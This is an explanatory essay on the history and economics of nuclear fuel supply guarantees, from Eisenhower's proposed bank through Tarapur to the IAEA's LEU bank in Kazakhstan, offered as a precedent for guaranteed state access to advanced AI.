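# Nuclear fuel banks and supply guarantees as precedents for guaranteed access to AI

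## What is enriched uranium, and why would one state guarantee another's supply?

Enriched uranium contains a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than the 0.7% found in natural uranium. Most nuclear power stations need it as fuel. Nuclear power supplies electricity in 31 countries (Goodman, 2026, *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*), but only about a dozen countries have plants that enrich uranium, and most of the others buy it. Since the 1950s, states that enrich uranium have promised fuel to states that do not. The firmest kind of promise is a supply guarantee, which commits to providing a state with fuel even if someone cuts off its normal supply for political reasons. Some guarantees are backed by a fuel bank, which is a physical stock of enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, owns one in Kazakhstan.

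Besides trade, suppliers were motivated by the risk that a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. They hoped that a state sure of its fuel would not build one. Governments now face a similar choice over advanced AI, since a few companies in a few countries train the strongest models and other states must either rely on access to those models or pay for a national programme. The nuclear record provides some seventy years of evidence on whether promised access makes a state less inclined to build its own capacity.

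### From the mine to the reactor

Uranium ore may contain as little as 0.1% uranium. A mill crushes the ore, leaches out the uranium with acid and sells it as uranium oxide powder, known as "yellowcake". Enrichment works on gas, so a conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. The enrichment plant divides this gas into two streams. One is the product, low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is defined as having less than 20% uranium-235. Most power reactors use LEU with 3 to 5%. The other stream, the "tails", has lost most of its uranium-235. A fabrication plant turns the LEU back into oxide, bakes it into ceramic pellets, seals the pellets in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies.

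Only a small fraction of the mined ore ends up in the fuel. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, a large, 1,000-megawatt reactor typically needs at least 20,000 tonnes of ore a year. That ore yields 211 tonnes of natural uranium, which becomes 24.3 tonnes of uranium in finished fuel after enrichment to 4.5%. Newer designs that burn 5% fuel more thoroughly need under 17 tonnes of uranium in finished fuel.

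LEU is a fungible commodity, but fuel assemblies have to be made to fit a particular reactor, so a state that receives LEU under a guarantee still needs a company willing to fabricate it into fuel. Operators replace about a third of a reactor's core every 12 to 18 months, so a cutoff does not start to affect a reactor until its next refuelling, or later if the state has a stock of fuel.

### Why the same machines serve reactors and bombs

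All of today's enrichment plants use gas centrifuges. A centrifuge is a tall, narrow rotor that spins in a vacuum. European centrifuges are 3 to 5 metres high and spin at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Gas molecules that contain the heavier isotope, uranium-238, drift towards the wall, and those with uranium-235 collect nearer the centre. The difference in mass is only about 1%, so one machine enriches the gas only slightly. Operators therefore connect machines into a cascade, in which each stage passes gas slightly richer in uranium-235 to the next.

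The same process can enrich uranium beyond 5%. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, cascades for reactor fuel and for weapons use the same centrifuges but differ in how operators connect them. Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched (HEU), and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

To see how close the two uses are, one needs a measure of effort. Percentage points will not do, since the step from 0.7% to 4% turns out to be harder than the step from 4% to 90%. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with the problem in 1941, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* recounts, by assigning a "value" to any mixture of the two isotopes. For a mixture in which the fraction x is uranium-235, the value per kilogram is

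V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope, so that well-stripped tails count as an achievement as much as rich product does. The work of enrichment is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

Work = P × V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed. Separative work is measured in separative work units (SWU). MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, explains that the industry prices its services in SWU because the work in an ideal cascade is proportional to the total flow of gas, and so to both the energy and the capital required.

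Suppose a plant starts from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) and leaves 0.3% in the tails. No uranium disappears, and no uranium-235 does either, which fixes the amounts: each kilogram of 4% product takes 9 kilograms of feed and leaves 8 kilograms of tails. The values per kilogram are 2.92 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplied by the masses (before rounding), they give 2.92 + 46.18 − 43.83, or about 5.3 SWU. The same sum for other products gives:

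| Product | Natural uranium per kg of product | Work per kg of product | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 9 kg | 5.3 SWU | 66% |
| 20% (the threshold of HEU) | 48 kg | 38 SWU | 90% |
| 90% (weapons) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The last column shows why diplomats worry about enrichment plants. Enriching uranium for a power reactor takes two thirds of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Most of the work is in removing uranium-238 at the start, which leaves little material to put through the machines afterwards.

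Take a plant that makes 20 tonnes of 4% fuel a year, roughly what one large reactor needs. Its capacity is about 105,500 SWU a year. Turned to weapons, it could produce some 550 kg of 90% uranium in that year, or about twenty bomb quantities if one bomb takes 25 kg. If it began with its own 4% product, the first 25 kg would take about 600 kg of LEU and 1,600 SWU, which is less than a week's work for the plant. (These are ideal figures. They leave out the time to reconnect the cascades, and any time lost to inspectors asking what is going on.)

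An enrichment plant far too small to fuel a reactor can still alarm neighbouring states, because it could enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Producing one bomb quantity a year from natural uranium takes about 4,800 SWU, less than a twentieth of what the single reactor needs. European centrifuges deliver 40 to 100 SWU a year each, so in theory 50 to 120 of them would be enough.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

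The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been the legal framework for every supply guarantee since. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, if they do so "in conformity with Articles I and II" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The article does not mention enrichment, and states have argued ever since about whether the right includes it.

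Iran has enriched uranium for two decades on the basis of this article, which it reads as covering any technology that a state uses peacefully under inspection. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, rejected that reading in *Obama’s chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights* (2009), arguing that the right is to nuclear energy itself and not to any particular way of obtaining it. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, rely on the negotiating history, in which some countries tried and failed to write a right to the whole fuel cycle into the treaty. British and Swedish diplomats, among others, wanted fuel-making prohibited and were told that the matter would come up later, but it never did.

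Goodman, who spent thirty years on the subject at the US State Department, reaches a different conclusion from the same history. He agrees that the negotiators rejected amendments that would have spelled out a right to fuel-cycle technology. But American officials also told other governments during the talks that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under safeguards, and the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Goodman treats such statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the text together.

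All of this best fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2006) reading that the treaty contains no explicit right to possess enrichment technology and no specific ban on it. In practice, a state may enrich uranium as long as it keeps its other obligations, but no other state has to help it. Sokolski and Squassoni are persuasive that nobody granted a right to enrich, but less persuasive that its absence matters much, because a sovereign state does not need a treaty's permission to do what the treaty does not prohibit.

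People still disagree about whether the NPT limits enrichment. At the Doha Forum in early December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said NPT members have the right to enrich uranium up to "three point something percent". Iran's mission in Vienna replied that there is no limit for peaceful purposes and gave 20% uranium for medical isotopes as an example. Iran is correct about the treaty's text, as *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post, explains. Guterres may have been thinking of the 3.67% ceiling that Iran accepted in its 2015 deal with the major powers, which applied only under that deal.

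Suppliers therefore cannot claim that a treaty requires a buyer not to enrich uranium. If they want the buyer to forgo enrichment, they have to offer something in return.

### What inspectors check

Article III of the NPT obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, each state declares its material and the plants that handle it, and inspectors check this account to verify that the state has diverted none of the material to weapons. The agreement doesn't limit the size of an enrichment plant or require the state to have an economic use for one.

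That leaves two gaps. The first is that a state may not declare a plant. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, says in Asterisk that the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq, Romania and North Korea in the 1990s led the IAEA to write an Additional Protocol. The protocol gives inspectors more information and easier access, but it binds only the states that accept it, which number about 140.

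The other gap is that a state can declare a plant, open it to inspectors and follow every rule, then later decide to use it for weapons. Yudin (2010), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that a state with such a plant can be in full compliance with the NPT and still be a "screwdriver turn" from a weapon. Article X of the treaty also lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

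Sokolski and Squassoni contend that inspectors might notice a diversion too late, because any country that makes fuel could have bombs within weeks or months. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 also argued that inspection could never make nationally owned enrichment safe. Goodman puts more trust in the system, under which safeguarded work is presumed peaceful and a state that hides activities loses that presumption, as Iran did when the IAEA confirmed undeclared work in 2003. The separative-work figures support Sokolski and Squassoni on speed, but they don't show whether a government would risk detection, and most governments that could have built a bomb have chosen not to.

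### The bargain

If inspection gives late warning at a large enrichment plant, the safest option is not to build one, and this is the case for a supply guarantee. The supplier commits to deliver fuel and hopes in return that there will be one fewer place where uranium could be enriched from 4% to 90%. The buyer gets fuel without the cost and technical difficulty of enriching uranium itself. Rauf (2015) describes such mechanisms as a backup for when the commercial market fails a particular customer, meant to make new enrichment plants unnecessary.

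Suppliers have always found it awkward to settle what the buyer owes in return. A supplier can ask the buyer to renounce enrichment on its own territory, or it can ask for nothing and trust that a well-supplied state will lose interest in enriching. In 2004 President George W. Bush offered reliable access to fuel to countries that would renounce both enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel). Goodman writes that some governments suspected an attempt to take away a right. By 2010, according to Yudin, there was broad agreement that guarantees should not depend on renunciation and should work through incentives. That made guarantees easier to accept, but it also meant that a state could accept one and still build an enrichment plant.

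### Four motives for enriching at home

A state may want its own enrichment plant because foreign supply might stop. This is a legitimate motive, and not only for weak states. American reactor owners bought 15 million SWU in 2024, and 81% of it was foreign, according to official figures reported by Power Magazine. Russia alone supplied 20%, slightly more than the United States. Buyers have few suppliers to choose from. In 2022, four companies from Russia, western Europe and China held practically all of the world's enrichment capacity, and Russia's Rosatom had 44%. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, many Western utilities tried to find other suppliers, and Western enrichers began to add capacity.

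A state that hedges wants a shorter path to a nuclear weapon but has not decided to build one. Robichaud estimates that two dozen countries keep some such latent ability. Any government that hedges will describe its plant as insurance rather than admit this motive, and a plant built only for insurance would look much the same.

Concerns about status are harder to measure, but they are clear in the diplomacy. Yudin collected the objections of states that do not supply fuel and found a fear among them that the guarantee schemes were a way to deny them advanced technology in the name of non-proliferation. A guarantee can make this grievance worse because it separates countries trusted with centrifuges from those trusted only with fuel deliveries, even though the treaty system's founding text promises peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination".

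A state may also want an enrichment industry for the jobs, skills, exports and smaller import bill. On the figures, this looks like the weakest of the four motives for a newcomer. A large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, which cost about $13 million at the March 2022 spot price of $92 per SWU. The World Nuclear Association describes a market with surplus capacity and high barriers to entry, and recent small producers have not prospered. Argentina restarted an old plant in 2010, stopped it in 2018 and never used it commercially. Japan planned to have 1.5 million SWU a year installed by 2022 but had only about 75,000. Governments do build industries that lose money, but when they do, it is reasonable to suspect that they have another motive as well.

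### When a state builds

These motives fit into a simple rule. A state builds its own enrichment plant when

p × L + V > C

Here p is the state's estimate of the chance of a cutoff over the life of the plant, and L is the loss a cutoff would cause. V is the monetary value of the capability apart from supply, including hedging, status and industry (it is unrelated to Dirac's value function). C is the full cost of building, including development, running costs and any punishment or obstruction by other states. The insurance motive is p × L, and a guarantee mainly lowers p.

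Invented but plausible numbers can illustrate the size of this effect. A country has ten large reactors, whose electricity is worth $50 a megawatt-hour. If a cutoff idled them all for a year, L would be about $4 billion, some thirty times the cost of a year's enrichment. Two American centrifuge projects of the 2000s had budgets of $600 to $900 per SWU of yearly capacity. At that rate, a plant for ten reactors would cost around $1 billion, but this example assumes a full cost of $2 billion. If the government puts p, the chance of a cutoff, at 20%, the plant is worth $800 million to it as insurance, and it builds only if V is above $1.2 billion. If a guarantee lowers p to 5%, the insurance is worth $200 million, and V has to be above $1.8 billion.

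So the guarantee changes a state's decision only if its V lies between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion. A state with a lower V would not build even without the guarantee, so its acceptance is no evidence that the guarantee worked. A state with a V above $2 billion would build even under a perfect guarantee, with p at zero. A state that turns down an offer of fuel may have a high V and be using talk of energy security as cover for a weapons option, but it may also have decided that the offer hardly changed its p.

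It would have grounds to think so whenever the guarantor is also the party most likely to cut off supply. A government that would break its ordinary supply contracts during a political quarrel might well break its emergency promises in the same week. A source of fuel that the quarrel cannot affect lowers p.

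## What did suppliers promise before 1990, and why did buyers stop trusting them?

### Eisenhower's bank

The idea of a fuel bank is older than the IAEA. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that states hand over part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store this "bank of fissionable material" (quoted in Rauf) and allocate it to peaceful uses, especially generating electricity for countries short of power.

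Eisenhower also had disarmament in mind. Material that the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to the bank would no longer be available for bombs, so the plan made little sense unless both took part. American interest in the bank rose and fell with the chances of Soviet participation, according to Fischer's official history of the IAEA. Moscow was dismissive at first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world, and the American negotiator Gerard Smith later recalled having to tell his own secretary of state that Molotov understood the technology better. By November 1954 American officials were talking about a "clearing house" that would pass on requests for material without holding any. In July 1955 the Soviet Union joined the talks and pledged 50 kg of uranium-235 in the form of LEU, and the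 Americans partly returned to the idea of a bank. The IAEA's Statute of 1956 therefore allows the agency to receive, store and distribute nuclear material, and does not let it refuse fissile material that a member offers.

Hardly any material came through the IAEA. Many members of Congress preferred to supply other countries directly, because a bilateral agreement let Congress choose the recipient, apply American inspections and keep American uranium away from Soviet allies. By the end of 1959 the United States had such agreements with 42 countries. Buyers had little reason to object, since dealing with the manufacturer was usually simpler and no more expensive. Fuel was also easier to get than expected. In the 1963 U.S. Congress hearings *International Agreements for Cooperation*, Henry Smyth, the American representative at the IAEA, testified that supply through the agency had once looked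 very important but had not turned out that way.

For the next decade, then, a buyer outside the communist bloc had whatever assurance the United States wrote into its contracts.

### The American near-monopoly

In the early 1970s only the United States enriched uranium for export on a large scale. French and British plants covered little more than their own countries' needs, and the Soviet Union had just begun to offer enrichment to western Europe and Japan at slightly lower prices. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's military and civil nuclear programmes, owned three plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, that the government had built to make material for weapons. They used gaseous diffusion, an older method that forces uranium hexafluoride through a long series of porous barriers.

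The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the terms of sale in an early 1975 report. The AEC's policy was to assure fuel for the economic life of a reactor and to charge foreign customers the same price, on essentially the same conditions, as American utilities. The agreements between governments promised "equitable access", which American officials had explained to Congress and to other governments as first come, first served. The price in the long-term contracts was $42.10 per SWU. A large reactor needed about 100,000 SWU a year, which cost about $4.2 million.

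A newcomer could not match the American price for enrichment. The AEC's head, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress in June 1974 that American enrichment was "an extraordinary and unique bargain". According to her *Opening Statement* (Ray, 1974), the price reflected what the plants had cost to build in the 1940s and 1950s, and the law limited the AEC to recovering the government's costs. Enrichment from any new plant, whoever owned it, would probably cost significantly more. A government that built its own plant therefore had to value independence enough to pay the difference on every unit.

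American officials knew that this dependence gave them leverage. Late in 1974 an interagency group reviewed enrichment policy for the president. Its report, the Office of the Historian's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, observes that customers' need for regular refuelling helped to enforce their non-proliferation promises. For buyers, this leverage was a risk, since it worked only if they believed the supplier might stop deliveries.

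In May 1973 the AEC tightened its terms. It had previously asked for about a year's notice, but its new "fixed-commitment" contracts required customers to sign eight years before the first delivery and commit to at least ten years of purchases. The AEC wanted firm orders as a basis for planning the next enrichment plant. As a transitional rule, customers whose first deliveries fell between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign.

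### The suspension of June 1974

European utilities showed little interest at first. At the end of May 1974, the AEC's Brussels office expected them to request fuel for only seven reactors. A month later, western Europe had requested fuel for 33. The oil crisis had led governments to plan more nuclear power, and the deadline was close.

The AEC did not have the capacity to meet all the demand. It estimated that its three plants could supply about 290,000 megawatts of reactors. By the end of June it had signed contracts for 273,000 and had requests pending for another 91,000. Changing how it ran the plants and using more natural uranium could raise the total to 320,000, which still left it 44,000 megawatts short.

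On 9 June 1974 the AEC stopped signing long-term contracts. By the end of the month, contracts were pending for 93 reactors, 15 American and 78 foreign. The AEC made an exception for four reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Richard Nixon had personally promised those countries contracts.

The AEC announced on 6 August how it would divide its remaining enrichment capacity. All 15 American reactors got firm contracts, as did 33 of the foreign ones. The other 45 foreign reactors got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved the reuse of plutonium as reactor fuel and so reduced the demand for enrichment. The AEC would sign no more long-term contracts and expected private companies to build the next enrichment plants.

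Three days before he left office, Nixon declared that the United States would supply the 45 reactors in any event. But there was no plant to back the promise, and the GAO found that no private company had firmly committed to building one. The only group with a definite project, a plant costing about $3 billion, had just lost two of its three members. The government had a stockpile, which the GAO considered a stopgap.

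The AEC also stopped allocating contracts first come, first served. In strict order of application, Japan would have received firm contracts for 25 of its 27 reactors and western Europe for one of its 33. The AEC had always argued that any preferential distribution would undermine America's reputation as a dependable supplier. After consulting the State Department, it took six contracts from Japan and gave five of them to France, West Germany and Spain and the sixth to Puerto Rico.

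Even a nominal role for the IAEA made an American promise harder to set aside. Mexico was buying two American reactors under an agreement that included the IAEA, though Fischer calls the arrangement "purely pro forma" and the text stated that the agency guaranteed nothing. Because of that agreement, the AEC gave Mexico two firm contracts, although its application date would have qualified it only for conditional ones.

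The GAO's account suggests that the suspension resulted from a shortage of capacity, which AEC witnesses had predicted a year earlier, and was not a sanction for India's first nuclear test three weeks before. No reactor went without fuel, since the first deliveries under these contracts were at least four years away. But buyers learned that their only large supplier could stop taking orders at short notice, put its own utilities first and divide the rest through diplomacy.

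The officials who reviewed the policy that autumn wrote that the "contracting gap" gave foreign customers more and more reason to look for other suppliers or to start and expand their own enrichment programmes. The GAO said only that the uncertainty might have further encouraged new suppliers, a weaker claim that fits the dates better.

### Which plants came first

By June 1974 western Europe had two enrichment companies. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, uses centrifuges. Eurodif, led by France, built a gaseous diffusion plant in the Rhône valley.

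| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| Late 1969 | President Georges Pompidou of France launches the project that becomes Eurodif |
| August 1971 | Urenco is founded |
| 1972 | France, Belgium, Italy and Spain agree to build a plant together |
| 1973 | The four countries and Sweden form the company Eurodif |
| May 1973 | The AEC introduces its stricter contracts |
| 18 May 1974 | India tests a nuclear explosive |
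| **9 June 1974** | **The AEC suspends new long-term contracts** |
| 1977 | The main nuclear exporters agree to restrain sales of enrichment technology |
| 1978 | The US Congress passes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act |
| 1979 | Eurodif opens its plant |

So the suspension cannot explain why either company exists. Europeans decided to enrich uranium while American supply was cheap and seemed reliable. France wanted full control over its own fuel cycle, which no contract with Washington could have provided. By the rule set out earlier, these governments had a high V or already put p well above zero.

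They also still wanted American fuel. West Germany accounted for ten of the 33 late European requests and France for eight. Urenco's expansion was running about two years behind schedule, and France now planned so many more reactors that its share of Eurodif would no longer be enough. Enriching at home gave both countries a second source.

The suspension probably mattered more to undecided states. Iran received conditional offers for six reactors and soon took a stake in Eurodif. Brazil's American fuel contract came from the same queue.

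### India's test and the 1978 Act

India's test used plutonium, not enriched uranium. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT and called the test a peaceful explosion, with possible uses in mining and earth-moving. Canada considered the test a breach of its agreement with India.

The consequences nevertheless affected states that only wanted reactor fuel. Late in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to bring the exporting countries together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1977 guidelines asked members to exercise "restraint" in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology. Fischer writes that in practice this ended all authorised exports of both for many years. A state that distrusted its fuel supplier could still switch suppliers or build its own plant without official help,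 but it could no longer expect to buy one.

The US Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which generally limited American nuclear exports to states that accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material with no American connection. The NPT's nuclear-weapon states were exempt. Nearly all existing agreements already required American consent for reprocessing and re-export. The Act extended this requirement to material produced with American equipment, and governments took the Act to mean that the United States would judge each reprocessing request separately and strictly. Fischer says the Act in effect called for renegotiating almost every American nuclear agreement.

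Most NPT members already met the safeguards condition, but several still resented the Act. They saw the United States as demanding changes to agreed contracts and threatening to break them if the buyer refused. Switzerland, which was struggling to get American consent to reprocess its used fuel, was among the critics at the NPT's 1980 review conference.

American law also provided for new supply guarantees. The U.S. Code's *United States Initiatives to Provide Adequate Nuclear Fuel Supply* let the president negotiate international undertakings, but Congress had to approve any binding one other than a treaty before it could be made, while the new export conditions needed no further vote.

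### Tarapur

India's Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, shows what could happen to a guarantee under the new law. It had two American reactors and was the first nuclear power station in a developing country. India had originally planned to use natural uranium, which needs no enrichment and would have spared it from depending on a supplier of enriched fuel. According to a State Department official at the 1963 hearings, an American company asked India to consider enriched-uranium designs as well, and two American firms then submitted the lowest bids. The United States offered a loan of up to $80 million and let India defer payment for the first load of fuel.

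The United States made India a firm promise of nuclear fuel in their agreement of August 1963. Under Article II, it would sell India "all requirements" of enriched uranium for Tarapur, up to a net total of 14,500 kg of uranium-235. The agreement ran for 30 years, to allow for construction and 25 years of operation. The AEC told Congress that Article II carried out its new policy of assuring foreign reactor owners of a long-term supply. The agreement made equipment exports subject to American licensing rules, but Article II included no such condition for fuel.

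In return, India promised to run the station only on American fuel, which gave Washington control over what happened to the fuel. India objected in principle to safeguards on imported equipment, but according to Article VI it accepted them at Tarapur because the station would use only fuel supplied by the United States. Under the exclusivity clause, India could not turn to another supplier without American agreement, and its reason for accepting inspections depended on continued American deliveries.

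By the late 1970s the AEC no longer existed, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to license each shipment. In April 1978, a few weeks after the Act became law, the commissioners split two to two on whether to allow the export of 7,638 kg of LEU that India had contracted to buy years earlier. President Jimmy Carter overruled them. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India* (The American Presidency Project), he recalled that the United States had agreed to supply all of Tarapur's fuel and argued that a refusal would make it harder to persuade India to accept full safeguards.

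The Act allowed a grace period before the safeguards condition applied. India submitted two more applications, in September 1978 and August 1979, for a total of 39,718 kg. The State Department considered both applications to fall within the grace period, but the commission disagreed and declined to issue the licences in May 1980. Carter overruled it again. He argued that a refusal might allow India to claim that the United States had broken the agreement and thereby released India from its duty not to reprocess the American fuel it already held (Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*). His argument implied that a supplier's consent rights depend on its continued deliveries.

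Congress could still block the shipment if both houses voted against it. The House voted against it on 18 September by 298 votes to 97, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India*. Six days later the Senate let the fuel go by 48 votes to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Seventeen years earlier the United States had promised India all the fuel Tarapur needed, but this delivery depended on a two-vote margin in the Senate. Carter also made clear that his order set no precedent for an exception to the safeguards condition, which left little hope for later applications.

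American deliveries eventually stopped, and France took over. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a paper for the American Historical Association, finds that Washington had settled on France by late 1979 because it wanted a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet. ThePrint reports that President Ronald Reagan offered the arrangement to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1982, and that India and France announced their deal that November. The United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America* records that the American and Indian governments amended the 1963 agreement on 30 November.

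Indians remember the episode as a betrayal. The strategic analyst Brahma Chellaney has written that the United States cut off Tarapur in the mid-1970s and left it "high and dry" (Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*). The date is wrong, since Carter authorised shipments in 1978 and 1980, and Washington helped to find the replacement. But the grievance doesn't depend on the date, because India had kept to the exclusivity clause and a law passed 15 years after the agreement had added a condition that India had never accepted. Americans could answer that India had changed the situation by exploding a nuclear device. Both points are fair, and the 1963 agreement didn't specify which would prevail, as a guarantee must if it is meant to survive a political quarrel.

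Chellaney also points out that the United States kept the right to suspend fuel supplies unilaterally in its later nuclear agreement with India.

### Two attempts at a common guarantee

Carter knew that his policy had alarmed other governments. In October 1977 he opened the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a technical study that eventually involved 66 countries and 133 meetings. He hoped it would show that reprocessing carried a greater risk of proliferation than disposing of used fuel as waste, and so persuade other governments to follow American policy.

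INFCE declined to rank the fuel cycles. It concluded that a decision to acquire nuclear weapons is essentially political and does not depend on which fuel cycle a country uses. It did take the buyers' worries seriously, and the participants said in their closing statement of February 1980, printed in the IAEA Bulletin, that they had found ways to strengthen assurances of supply while minimising the risk of proliferation. But INFCE was a study and could not commit anyone to deliver fuel. Congress had also set the American conditions in the 1978 Act, before the study was finished.

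In June 1980, the IAEA's board set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply to work out how states could obtain nuclear supplies "on a more predictable and long-term basis" in line with non-proliferation. About 50 states took part, and they agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. The United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982) describes the committee's first two years. One working group collected draft principles for nuclear cooperation. Another discussed emergency and back-up mechanisms. Yugoslavia sketched one possible design for these, and the IAEA's staff described four. In April 1982, the committee saw "good prospects" for an agreed document on principles.

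No guarantee followed, because the members could not agree on when a supplier may refuse to deliver, which is the main thing a supply guarantee has to settle. All the main suppliers wanted safeguards at least on whatever they exported. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries insisted on safeguards on everything nuclear in the buyer's country. Importers outside the NPT wanted as few restrictions as possible, and some would happily have done without IAEA safeguards. Because the committee decided by consensus, each camp could block an agreement. The committee's work ended in 1987 without a result. That year a delegate told the agency's General Conference that the committee had not succeeded after more than five years, according to the IAEA's record of the meeting.

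Yudin attributes the failure of the multilateral proposals of the 1970s to political and economic causes, including the Cold War and the slowdown in nuclear construction late in the decade. The slowdown also made the committee's work less urgent. In 1974, Ray had suspected that utilities were exaggerating their needs to secure a place in the queue, and that the early 1980s might bring a surplus of enriched uranium. INFCE still expected nuclear power to expand rapidly and uranium to run short, but neither happened. Nuclear supply became a buyers' market, and most countries could get fuel without difficulty.

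Competition among sellers probably protected an ordinary customer better than anything the committee could have drafted. But it did not help a state if the sellers agreed not to supply it. By 1995 every major exporter except China required importers to accept comprehensive safeguards, and only India, Israel and Pakistan had not done so.

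## How does the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan work?

The committee that gave up in 1987 had tried to get suppliers to agree on when they may refuse to deliver. The next attempt avoided that question by having the IAEA own a stock of LEU. The agency could then help a state that had lost its supply, and would not need to ask any supplier for more. The IAEA keeps the stock in 60 steel cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan. NTI's *Sam Nunn Lauds Kazakhstan’s Commitment to Nonproliferation at LEU Bank Signing Ceremony* describes this reserve as the first international fuel bank outside the control of any single country.

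### Thirteen years from offer to delivery

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a stock of low-enriched uranium (LEU). Zoryana Vovchok, an IAEA official, describes the terms in a 2011 volume edited by Yudin. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors had to approve the stock, and member states had to add $100 million in money or LEU. NTI left the location, structure and rules of access to the agency and its members. It set a 2008 deadline for meeting the two conditions, then extended it three times, finally to September 2011.

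By May 2009 governments had pledged more than $100 million for the bank: $49.5 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The Board approved the bank only on 3 December 2010, by a vote, after many developing countries had objected that such schemes might erode their right to enrich uranium.

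Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, formally offered to host the bank in July 2011. The negotiations took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf, who coordinated the IAEA's work on the bank until 2012, blames on the inexperience of both sides and the agency's own demands. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015, and the storage building opened two years later. In 2018 the IAEA signed contracts with two vendors, France's Orano and Kazakhstan's national company Kazatomprom. Orano's 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, and the IAEA counts the bank as operational from that day. Kazatomprom's 28 cylinders completed the stock on 10 December.

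The fuel bank took 13 years and a month to go from offer to operation. Getting approval, reaching the host agreement, and building and stocking the bank each took between four and five years. By comparison, Eurodif had built an entire enrichment plant in about six years.

Donors pledged about $150 million, which should cover set-up and running costs until 2036, according to Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*. In 2015 the IAEA had expected the same sum to last at least ten years. *LEU Bank / First Delivery Sees $150 Million Kazakhstan Facility Become Operational* (Dalton, 2019) reported that the estimate had risen to 20 years by the first delivery. This was probably because enriched uranium had become cheaper. None of the money comes from the IAEA's regular budget, so governments that disliked the idea did not have to finance it. Kazakhstan charges one euro a year in rent and pays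 the ordinary storage costs, including electricity, heating and its own staff.

### What 90 tonnes covers

The bank holds 90 tonnes of LEU, enriched to at most 4.95%. Jawerth writes that this is typically enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type, or for three reloads. The two amounts are equivalent because a reload is about a third of a core.

Three reloads would keep a country's only reactor running for three to four and a half years, a long time in which to find another supplier or settle a dispute. The country with ten reactors in the earlier example would use up the whole bank in four or five months. The guarantee therefore helps countries new to nuclear power most and makes little difference to a state with a large nuclear industry.

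The bank is small because the IAEA promised that it would not distort the commercial market. Rauf points out that this market supplies more than 380 reloads a year.

Descriptions of the bank differ on what the 90 tonnes refers to. The IAEA's page gives the figure as 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, while Jawerth and others write of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Uranium makes up only 67.6% of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 90 tonnes of the compound would contain only about 61 tonnes of uranium.

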